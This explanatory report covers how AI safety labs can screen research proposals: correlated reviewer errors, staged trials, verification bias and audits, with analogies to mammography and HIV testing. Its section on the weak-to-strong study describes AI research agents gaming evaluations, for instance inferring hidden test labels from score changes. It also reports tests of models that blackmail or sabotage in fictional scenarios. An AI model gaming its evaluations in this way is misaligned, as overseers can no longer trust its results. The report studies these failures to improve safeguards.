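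One suggestion is to borrow methods from forecasting and from engineering safety cases, such as Bayesian networks that map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Another is to rely on a few key studies. This leaves fewer correlations to work out, but the lab has to trust whoever selects the studies.

### Do copies of one model count as separate reviewers?

If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a second copy adds no information. Suppose the lab runs B and an exact copy of B, and both approve a proposal. Treating the two approvals as independent multiplies the odds by 100 and gives a 92% chance that the technique works, but the true chance is still 53%.

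Averaging the answers of several copies of a model removes some of the error if those answers vary at random. It would also cancel the order effect in TASTE if the lab asked once with each proposal first. But no number of copies will correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

For a panel of $n$ equally good reviewers whose impressions have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging multiplies d′ by the square root of

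$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

This is the *effective number* of reviewers, the number of independent reviewers that would do as well. It equals $n$ when $\rho$ is 0, and it equals 1 for any $n$ when $\rho$ is 1.

The same formula, applied to errors, shows that large panels of AI judges can add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 items with known answers and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.391. At that correlation, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

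Using different models may help less than it seems. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. On one dataset, errors were clearly more correlated within model families than between them, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent ones. These tests didn't involve research proposals, where errors could be more or less correlated.

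A lab should be especially careful when the same model writes and reviews the proposals. If the model overlooks a flaw in its own idea, a reviewer with the same weights may well overlook it too. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about shared weights suggests this is likely, although they don't test it.

### What a second reader adds in breast screening

In many countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, a practice called *double reading*. If both consider it normal, the woman isn't called back. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides, a step called *arbitration*. Radiologists in Sweden and Norway also discuss cases that both readers found suspicious, while most English centres recall those women immediately.

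*Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) used the records of about 3.2 million examinations in these three countries. Only two people had read each mammogram, so there was no record of what a different pair would have decided. The team therefore fitted a model in which each radiologist has their own tendency to recall women and each mammogram has its own tendency to look suspicious. They then simulated 365 screening days, with 4,000 examinations and 16 readers a day, and counted a pair's verdict as positive if either reader flagged the case.

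The table compares those results with rough figures for performance after arbitration, based on the programmes' actual numbers of recalls, cancers found at screening and cancers diagnosed before the next screening.

| | One reader | Either of two readers | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden:** sensitivity | 60% | 68% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 3.5% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
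| **England:** sensitivity | 79% | 85% | 81% |
| False-positive rate | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| **Norway:** sensitivity | 70% | 81% | 76% |
| False-positive rate | 5.1% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Flagging a case when either reader is suspicious mostly has the same effect as making one reader more willing to flag. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise, and d′ barely changes. Most of the improvement in judgement seems to come from arbitration, which cleared many of the false alarms and dismissed only a few cancers. The evidence is imperfect because it compares simulated readers with real programmes, but the pattern is the same in all three countries.

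The readers also shared many of their errors. A random pair of Swedish readers found about 68% of cancers, but would have found about 84% if the two had missed cancers independently. Adding a second reader gave about a third of the gain expected from independent readers in Sweden, 40% in England and half in Norway. These figures imply a correlation between readers' misses of 0.47 to 0.69, higher than the 0.39 for the nine AI judges. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, though, and some of the cancers may not have been visible to anyone at the time of screening. Some second readers may also have known the first reader's verdict. Even so, we can't assume that human reviewers err independently just because they are different people.

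### Does it help to pair opposites?

Gommers and colleagues also tested whether the choice of partner matters. Pairing readers with opposite false-positive rates, or opposite sensitivities, was no better than pairing them at random. Pairing readers with similar false-positive rates worked best, cutting false positives by 3% to 5% without significantly changing sensitivity. Pairing readers with similar sensitivities lowered the share of cancers found.

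Part of the reason is that when either reader can trigger a positive, two lenient readers flag many of the same healthy women, so they raise fewer false alarms in total than if each had a strict partner. Overlap also means that pairing readers with similar sensitivities finds fewer cancers in total, because two sensitive readers find many of the same cancers and two less sensitive readers miss many of the same ones.

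This isn't a strong reason to avoid pairing A with B, because they differ much more than most of these radiologists do. Suppose a lab has two reviewers like A and two like B, splits its proposals equally between two pairs, and accepts a proposal if either reviewer in the pair approves it. If errors are independent, mixed pairs would find 95% of the working techniques and let through 43% of the duds, while matched pairs would find 87% and let through 37%. At a base rate of 10%, mixed pairs are better if the cost ratio is above about 7. Mixed pairs also treat proposals more equally, because with matched pairs a working technique would have a 99% chance of approval from the lenient pair but a 75% chance from the strict pair.

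Two other studies agree that random pairing provides most of the benefit. In an earlier analysis of real pairs, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Pairing strategy has minimal impact on double reading in mammography* describes, Gommers's team found no significant difference between pairing strategies. Brennan, Ganesan and Eckstein (2019), in *Benefits of Independent Double Reading in Digital Mammography*, calculated the results of 10,395 ways to pair radiologists who had all read the same cases. Sixteen radiologists took part and there were three sets of cases. (There are 10,395 ways to divide 12 people into pairs and about two million for 16, so perhaps only 12 of them were paired at a time.)

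Double reading improved performance over single reading by 0.05 to 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 20 best pairing schemes gained 0.07 to 0.10 and the 20 worst gained 0.03 to 0.06. Since the best 20 were chosen from thousands, some of their advantage is probably luck. Sensitivity and specificity both improved, which can't happen if a lab accepts a technique whenever either reviewer approves it, because that rule can only add false positives. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) also reports more true positives and fewer false positives with majority and quorum rules for groups of radiologists.

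### The MASAI trial

MASAI, conducted in Sweden, was the first randomised controlled trial of AI-supported mammography screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

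| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). With no change in specificity, it is equivalent to an increase in d′ from about 2.8 to 3.0, so greater leniency alone doesn't explain the AI arm's result. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which the AI arm had 44% less screen-reading work and found 29% more cancers.

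Kohli also writes that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. This overstates the evidence, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's purpose was to show that AI was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients, because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening, whether or not finding it helped. Applying the published rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 76 more cancers found at screening in the AI arm, but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the trial's two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm.

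MASAI shows that a group of reviewers can become more accurate with less human work if the second human opinion goes to selected cases. It doesn't show what happens when a lab adds an AI's independent vote to a person's, because the radiologists could use the AI's output while they read. The trial also can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of choosing how many people read each case.

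### Using two reviewers for research proposals

A lab could adapt a simple procedure from breast screening. Two people read each proposal and record their verdicts and scores before they talk. The lab tests the proposals that both approve, rejects those that neither approves, and sends the rest to a third reviewer or a discussion. If trials take extremely few resources or losing a good technique would be extremely harmful, the lab can test the split cases without arbitration.

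Arbitration may work less well for research than for mammograms. A second look at an image can show that a suspicious shadow is harmless. Baig and colleagues traced about a third of disagreements over safety proposals to misreadings, unclear text or gaps in background knowledge, which a third person could often resolve. Much of the rest came from different expectations about the facts or different priorities, where an arbitrator may only add another opinion.

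The third reviewer should know things the other two don't, because someone from another speciality is more likely to notice a flaw that both have missed. A lab can change a reviewer's strictness by moving the cutoff on their scores, but it can't give an interpretability researcher years of experience with monitoring AI agents. The third reviewer can be worth asking even if they are a weaker judge overall, as C is.

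A lab would find it hard to check how far its reviewers' errors overlap. B approves only 5% of duds, so a test set with 62 duds would contain about three that B approves, far too few to estimate what share of them A also approves. Estimating that share to within 15 percentage points would take about 820 duds. Until a lab has that many, it should assume that two approvals are weaker evidence than the Chair–Varshney rule implies. At a base rate of 10%, the chance that a technique works after both A and B approve it is probably between 53%, the chance after B's approval alone, and 71%, the chance if their errors were independent.

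## Screening in stages

When a lab asks A and B for verdicts at the same time, both review every proposal. In a staged process, each check after the first covers only the proposals that passed the previous one. The simplest example is a reviewer followed by a trial.

### Which check should come first

The usual advice is to start with a sensitive, cheap check and finish with a specific, costly one. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) recommends this order for HIV tests, with the most sensitive test first and the most specific ones second and third. ASLM's *Evidence and rationale for using WHO HIV testing strategies and algorithm* (2023) shows what repeated testing can achieve. It follows 100,000 blood samples, 5,000 of them HIV-positive, through three tests that each have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 98%:

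| | True positives left | False positives left |
|---|---|---|
| After one test | 4,950 | 1,900 |
| After two tests | 4,901 | 38 |
| After three tests | 4,851 | 0.8 |

The second and third tests remove nearly all the false positives, but they can't catch the 50 infections the first test missed. This is the main argument for making the first check sensitive.

The argument has a gap, because if a candidate must pass every check, a rejection at the last stage is as final as one at the first. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that when errors are independent, the order of the checks does not affect the final sensitivity or specificity. Whether A or B reads first, 45 working techniques and 18 duds pass both.

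The order does affect the cost, because only the first check has to handle every candidate. Suppose that check 1 costs $c_1$ and would reject a share $R_1$ of the whole pool, and define $c_2$ and $R_2$ in the same way for check 2. Starting with check 1 is cheaper when

$$c_1 + (1-R_1)\,c_2 < c_2 + (1-R_2)\,c_1$$

which simplifies to

$$\frac{c_1}{R_1} < \frac{c_2}{R_2}$$

The check with the lowest cost per rejection should therefore go first. A rejects 55% of proposals and B rejects 90.5%, so if they charge the same, B should go first. The lab then pays for 1,095 reviews, compared with 1,450 if A goes first. A should go first only if its reviews cost less than about 61% as much as B's.

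Medical examples give the same result. Böttcher and Felder compare two blood tests for prostate cancer, one with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 40%, the other with 51% and 78%. Assuming the tests cost the same, they find that the more specific one should go first. Parry, Easterbrook and Sands (2017), in *One or two serological assay testing strategy for diagnosis*, modelled hepatitis testing for WHO. At low prevalence, starting with the less specific test took 700 to 1,000 more tests per 10,000 people and changed no diagnoses.

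The usual advice is right when the sensitive check is much cheaper. CQUIN (2024), a network of HIV programmes, reports that adding another test to the sequence barely raised costs, because the first test accounts for most of the spending.

Parry and colleagues point out that putting A first is also right when disagreements get another look. In this setup, the second reviewer reads only what the first approved, and reviewer C decides if the second reviewer disagrees. If errors are independent, putting A first lets through 74% of working techniques and 11.5% of duds. Putting B first lets through only 48% and 2.8%, because nobody rechecks the proposals that B rejected.

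For research proposals, the second consideration matters more. At $25 a review, putting B first saves about $9,000 per 1,000 proposals, a small fraction of the price of one long trial.

### Following each reviewer with a trial

The running example has so far treated trials as infallible. Suppose instead that a trial has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, and that its errors are independent of the reviewers'. For 1,000 candidates at a base rate of 10%:

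| | Trials after A | Trials after B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials run | 450 | 95 |
| Real successes | 86 | 48 |
| False successes (duds that pass) | 18 | 2 |
| Chance that a technique that passes works | 83% | 95% |
| Trials per real success | 5.3 | 2.0 |

B is much cheaper per success on average, but that average doesn't show the cost of the extra successes from following A. Following A takes 355 more trials and finds 38 more real successes, or about 9.3 trials per extra success. At $160,000 a trial, each extra success costs about $1.5 million. A lab that values a working technique at more than this should follow A if it can afford all 450 trials and the extra false successes do little harm.

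If a lab can't afford to run trials on all of A's approvals, B may be the better first reviewer. With money for only 95 trials, a lab that picked at random from A's approvals would find about 18 real successes and 4 false ones, compared with 48 and 2 for B. To find as many real successes using A, the lab would need about 250 trials, which would cost about $40 million. The trial's errors don't change the number of trials needed, because it passes 95% of working techniques whichever reviewer approved them.

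The trial lets the lab tolerate a more lenient first review. Let $h$ be the harm from adopting one dud, measured in working techniques lost. Without a trial, A finds 40 more working techniques than B and adopts 315 more duds, so A is better only if $h$ is below 0.13. With a trial, A finds 38 more and adopts about 16 more duds, so A is better up to an $h$ of 2.4, ignoring the cost of the trials. The limit rises 19-fold, which is the trial's likelihood ratio (0.95/0.05). A trial that passed half of all duds would raise the limit less than twofold, so it would do little to justify a lenient first review.

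### How duds get through every stage

These figures assume that the trial and the reviewers make different mistakes. A second HIV test may add nothing if it reacts falsely to the same samples as the first, and WHO (2015) warns laboratories to check the tests they combine for this problem. Parry and colleagues explain that even different brands can share it, since manufacturers may buy the same raw materials, or the whole device, from one supplier.

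In the example, a trial with a specificity of 0.95 would pass 45 of the 900 duds. Suppose these 45 look good to everyone, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in a benchmark that the reviewers also trust. A and B would then approve all of them, so B's strictness would save the lab money but prevent no false successes. After screening by B, the trial would produce 48 real successes and 45 false ones, and a candidate that passed would have a 51% chance of working instead of 95%.

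Measuring how well two stages work together requires running both on the same cases. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* did this with two blood tests. The second test removed 92% of the false alarms, cutting the false-positive rate from 9.0% to 0.7%, but it also missed a fifth of the cancers that the first test had found, cutting sensitivity from 49.9% to 39.9%.

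False successes also accumulate when a lab tests many duds, even if the errors are independent. At a base rate of 1%, A would send 9 working techniques and 396 duds to trial. About 29 would pass, and about 20 of those would be duds. The problem gets worse when trials are cheap, because labs are then tempted to test everything. If none of the 1,601 methods in the August 2026 study of automated researchers had worked, a trial with a 5% false-positive rate would still have passed about 80 of them.

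### When a better test beats more candidates

Staging can also fail in a third way, when the final test measures the wrong thing. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue that this helps explain why drug development became less efficient even as its tools improved enormously. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

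In their model, each candidate has a score on a screening test and a true value, such as how well the drug would work in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is the test's *predictive validity*. The company advances candidates that score above a threshold. Screening more candidates lets it set a higher threshold and still have enough drugs to develop.

Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 did more to increase the share of selected candidates that work than screening ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise but be impressed by a tenfold gain in speed.

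How far this applies to a safety lab depends on how many candidates it screens. If 1% of candidates work and the test starts with a correlation of 0.5, the model gives roughly these results:

| Candidates selected | Share that work | With a correlation of 0.6 | With ten times as many screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 100 | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 34% | 52% | 46% |

A drug company screening huge libraries is closer to the second row, where improving the test helps more than adding candidates. A lab with a few hundred proposals is closer to the first row, where adding candidates helps slightly more. As the search grows, for instance when AI agents generate the ideas, the lab should spend more on improving the test.

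Adding stages doesn't make up for poor tests either. Scannell and Bosley compared sequences in which a tenth of candidates would truly succeed and each test passed its top tenth. Finding one success required screening 14 candidates with a single test that had a 0.9 correlation with the true outcome, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. These figures imply that the single test found about 71% of the good candidates, the pair 30% and the trio 14%. A second test that mostly repeats the first and has little connection with the true outcome can even lower the share of selected candidates that work.

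Companies can miss this problem because they usually judge each stage by whether the candidates it selects pass the next one. An early screen can look excellent because it predicts the results of an animal test well, even if neither predicts what happens in people. A safety lab would make the same mistake if it judged reviewers only by whether the techniques they chose passed a small-model trial, and never checked whether those trials predicted behaviour in deployment.

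Scannell and Bosley also offer a historical explanation: good disease models led to cures and fell out of use, leaving researchers with the diseases whose models predict poorly. The simulation shows that such a decline in the models' predictive quality could cancel large gains in speed, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

### From a score of 0.97 to a production model

The weak-to-strong study, published by Anthropic in April 2026, shows how a promising result can change from stage to stage. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, using a dataset about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Their best method scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.23 for the researchers' best attempt.

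A strict reviewer might have prevented some of this progress. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

The first safeguard was to look for cheating. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents also worked out the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the results.

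Their automatic safeguard was less effective. The tests also included problems unlike the training data: maths problems from another source and harder coding problems. Such problems often expose methods that rely on quirks of the training data, but here those methods still scored well because the unfamiliar problems contained the same patterns.

The next stage tested two of the methods on new tasks, adjusting only their settings. According to Anthropic, the best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code, a weakness that could not have shown up in the chat data.

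The last stage was production training on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this stage as the most effective one, but the technical post identifies it as the method that had scored 0.78. The technical post is more specific and probably right. If so, nobody has reported a production result for the method that scored 0.97.

At this stage, it became clear that the method depended on conditions in the original experiment. It needs the untrained model to have fairly clear preferences between replies, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. But Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of measuring the preferences, so the method might still work. Late checks can also produce false negatives, so a lab should find out why a technique failed before abandoning it.

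### Good scores that didn't carry over

In the study by Kutasov and colleagues, published in May 2026, the first stage was a set of fictional scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|
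| None of these datasets | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

This stage identified a weak technique. Every answer in the first dataset showed the model resisting temptation, yet training on it removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. But the scenarios couldn't distinguish between the last two datasets, which scored about the same.

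The automated audit in the second stage did distinguish between them. Even with the larger set of similar scenarios, the model had mostly learned to behave well in one kind of story.

Training on near-copies of the test scenarios also makes the test less informative, because a low rate of blackmail may then show only that the model has learned to handle those scenarios. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, the technique has lowered the predictive validity of the test used to judge it.

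A third stage checked whether the gains survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues started with versions of a smaller model that had been trained on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Some versions had also been trained on high-quality chats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The improvements lasted, so this stage rejected nothing, but it ruled out an important way for the technique to fail.

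Even the audit, an older version of Anthropic's own assessment, is only a proxy. Kutasov and colleagues write that their auditing can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

### The last check before deployment

The last check has to support a decision to rely on the technique, where a false positive can do far more harm than a wasted trial. These cases suggest that it should show four things:

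- The technique works in the model that the company will release, after all of its other training.
- It reduces the target failure on tests that nobody used to develop or choose it, including some that look nothing like its training data.
- Any side effects are smaller than a limit set in advance. "No significant drop" is not enough if the test could miss a large one.
- The result is not due to cheating. Anthropic concludes that automated research needs evaluations that the agents can't tamper with, and people who inspect both the results and the methods.

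The check must also include enough tests. If a model misbehaves in none of $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is about $3/n$. A record of no failures in 300 tests is compatible with a rate of 1%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The limit applies only to situations like the ones tested. If the lab runs ten techniques through the check and keeps the best, it needs fresh tests to confirm that technique's result.

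Reviewers' opinions can't replace this evidence. In the running example, a technique that A approves has an 83% chance of working if it then passes a trial, but at most about 71% if B's approval replaces the trial. The 71% figure assumes that A and B err independently, which is unlikely when both read the same proposal.

A reviewer also could not easily have seen the problems in these two studies by reading a proposal. Whether a method's first guesses would be good enough on code, or whether good behaviour in one set of stories would carry over to others, depended on how particular models responded to training. Reviewers are more useful for judging the tests themselves, because they can look for situations the tests leave out, which a good score would not reveal.

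## Learning from outcomes when rejected techniques are never tested

A lab learns from trials how well its reviewers choose, but only for the techniques they let through. If A advances a dud, the lab sees the trial fail, but if B rejects a working technique, the lab won't find out unless somebody else tests it. Medical researchers call this distortion *verification bias*, because doctors mostly order the definitive test for patients who have already tested positive. In machine learning it is called the *selective labels* problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the example of a lender, who can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

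In the running example, the lab's records would look like this:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 90 | 50 |
| Failed trials | 360 | 45 |
| Success rate | 20% | 53% |
| Working techniques rejected | no record (really 10) | no record (really 50) |

Reviewer B looks far better than Reviewer A. Calculating sensitivity from the tested techniques doesn't help, because each reviewer advanced all of their own tested techniques, so both would score 100%. A manager who wants a higher success rate will choose B and then ask B to be stricter, and each step means rejecting more good techniques.

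Selective records can also make reviewers look worse than they are, because reviewers who can't rank the top fifth of applications may still be good at recognising the bottom half. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) found that, among 102,740 funded grants with scores in the best 20%, the scores did little to predict which would be productive. But *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* points out that a fair test needs all the applications, or a random sample across the full range. In its data, the NIH had funded only 17.4% of 39,337 applications.

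### Comparing reviewers without testing what both reject

Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 1,000 proposals and the lab tests everything that either approves, which takes 482 trials if their errors are independent. A approved 90 techniques that worked, and B approved 50. The lab doesn't know how many working techniques the pool contains, but that number is the same for both reviewers, so A's sensitivity is 1.8 times B's.

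The lab also learns that following A brings 40 more successes and 315 more failures, or about 7.9 failures per extra success, which is the break-even cost ratio at a 10% base rate. The lab can therefore choose between A and B without knowing which good techniques both reviewers rejected.

Splitting the proposals at random between the reviewers also works, though less precisely. If each reviewer gets 500, A's half should produce about 45 successes and B's about 25. Both halves start with roughly the same number of working techniques, so B has probably missed about 20 more than A, give or take 15.

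### Testing a random sample of rejects

To find out what both reviewers miss, the lab has to test some rejected techniques. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain Begg and Greenes's standard correction. In their example, a scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

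Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 5 missed cancers came from biopsies of only a tenth of the 400 patients with normal scans, so about 50 of those 400 probably had cancer. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans had cancer. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

If a lab tests everything it advances and a random sample of its rejects, the formula is

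$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{successes among advanced}}{\text{successes among advanced} + \dfrac{\text{successes in the audit}}{\text{share of rejects audited}}}$$

An audit of 10% of A's 550 rejects takes 55 trials, and each success counts as ten. The sample contains one working technique on average, but the number varies a lot:

| Working techniques found | Chance | Estimated sensitivity of A |
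|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 82% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 75% or less |

About a third of the time, the lab would conclude that A never misses anything. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single false negative would have lowered that estimate to 70%.

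The same audit of B's 905 rejects would find about five working techniques. Nine times in ten it would find between two and eight, which gives an estimated sensitivity between 38% and 71%. That is enough to show that B misses many working techniques, but the audit takes about 90 trials, nearly doubling the number the lab runs when it follows B. At $160,000 each, the audit's trials would cost over $14 million. With the $8 automated trials in Chen and colleagues' study, the lab could test all 905 rejects for about $7,000.

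Errors in the trials distort an audit more than they distort ordinary results, because nearly all rejects are duds. A trial that passes 5% of duds would pass about four of the 85 duds in the sample from B's rejects, almost as many as the real successes. B's estimated sensitivity would then fall from 50% to about 36%. The lab should therefore repeat the trial of every reject that passes, preferably with a different test.

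The lab can concentrate the audit where it expects to find the most working techniques, provided that it selects proposals at random within each group and records their chance of selection. If the reviewers' errors are independent, 45 of the 50 working techniques that B rejected are among the 387 proposals that A liked and B rejected. Testing 17% of those 387 and 5% of the proposals that neither reviewer liked takes about as many trials as a flat 10% audit, but finds about eight working techniques instead of five and narrows the margin of error by about a sixth.

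If colleagues chose which rejected proposals to test, they would pick the promising ones and invalidate the calculation. The correction assumes that only the recorded verdict affected which proposals were tested. If decision-makers also relied on unrecorded information, the data may be consistent with more than one value for the error rates, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for some measures in that case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when all the relevant information is recorded. For instance, if reviewers have rejected every proposal of some kind, there are no trials of that kind to reweight.

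### Partial lotteries

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers approve the best proposals and reject the worst, and the rest enter a random draw. A and B disagree about 419 proposals, of which 50 work. If the lab has 100 trial slots for this group and fills them at random, it will find about 12 working techniques and estimate the group's success rate to within about 6 percentage points. Drawing at random loses little, because the conflicting verdicts nearly cancel out as evidence. The draw provides no information about proposals that both reviewers rejected, so those still need an audit.

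Funders have used lotteries, though mostly to answer other questions. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39). In a summary from HERC, Oxford's health economics centre, the team calls the study inconclusive but a proof of concept. The study measures the effect of funding on researchers, whereas a lab would compare the trial results of techniques chosen by lottery with those of techniques its reviewers approved.

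The British Academy has used a partial lottery for its £10,000 research grants since 2022 and extended it to a second programme in 2024 (Research Information, *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*). Its chief executive said that more people from ethnic minorities applied and won, and that people who were turned down were more accepting (Times Higher Education, *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). A lottery can therefore change who applies, which may change the base rate.

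The NIH used money from the 2009 US stimulus act to fund about 4,500 proposals that had scored well but fallen below the cutoff. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) found that papers from these projects had 13.8% less citation impact per dollar than papers from regular grants. The projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the most-cited 5%, but no more likely to produce nothing. The reviewers' ranking seems to have had some value near the cutoff, but the proposals just below it still had considerable value. The NIH didn't choose these projects at random, and the results don't show how proposals with poor scores would have done.

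### Following rejected work elsewhere

Other people pursue some rejected ideas, and tracking the results requires no extra trials. Siler, Lee and Bero tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), 808 were eventually published, and the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

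The journals accepted only 62 manuscripts, and a random draw of 62 from the 808 would have missed all 14 about one time in three. They also did better than chance overall, since manuscripts with lower review scores went on to receive fewer citations. The result is better evidence that strict selection loses excellent work than that these editors were unusually bad at recognizing it.

Many rejected ideas also disappear. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports that 71% of 24,900 papers rejected by ICLR never reappeared, while the rest were about as likely as accepted papers to change the direction of later research, judging by citation patterns. (The 71% may be too high, because the same analysis includes citation-based scores for 13,716 rejected papers, nearly twice as many as supposedly reappeared.)

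Suppose other labs test half of the working techniques B rejected and a tenth of the duds. They would test about 110 ideas and have 25 successes, a success rate of 23%. Applying that rate to all 905 rejects would put B's sensitivity at 20%, while counting only the 25 known successes would put it at 67%. The true figure is 50%. Outside successes therefore show that B missed at least 25 working techniques, but not how many it missed in total.

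Citations are a poor measure of whether a technique works. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other teams had repeated. Papers that replicated had 153 fewer citations on average than those that didn't, and only 12% of citations made after a failed replication acknowledged it. The relationship was reversed in *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations*, where reproducible models from 2013 to 2020 averaged 3.4 more citations than the others.

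People also cite work because they use it. MMBench, a set of test questions for AI models, was rejected after mediocre review scores, then gathered 1,618 citations. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trained an AI reviewer to favour papers that would be highly cited, includes this case but cautions that such examples don't prove the original reviewers wrong. A lab that sees a rejected technique succeed elsewhere should test it against the lab's own reference standard before counting the rejection as a false negative.

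### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

*Latent-class* methods do without trials altogether. They treat "works" as a hidden label and search for the base rate and error rates that would make the observed verdicts most likely. If two reviewers err independently, the share of proposals that both approve is

$$\pi S_1 S_2 + (1-\pi)F_1F_2$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $S$ is sensitivity and $F$ is the false-positive rate. For A and B this gives 6.3%, the 63 proposals in 1,000 that they both approve. Similar formulas cover the other three combinations of verdicts.

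Two reviewers and one pool don't provide enough information. The shares of techniques with each of the four combinations of verdicts must add up to 100%, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates per reviewer. The Hui–Walter method adds a second pool with a different base rate, which gives six independent shares for six unknowns. Adding a third reviewer instead would also be enough, since it gives seven independent shares for seven unknowns.

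The *Dawid–Skene* method handles larger panels. It can start with the majority verdict on each proposal and use those verdicts to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the chance that each proposal works, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind Hui–Walter. The base rate must differ between pools, each test must have the same error rates in both pools, and the errors must be independent. The first two assumptions may conflict for human reviewers, because people can become stricter when good proposals are rare. Dawid–Skene sorts proposals into distinct classes. If quality is a matter of degree, the model's scores keep some error no matter how many proposals are included, according to *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining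 AI judges.

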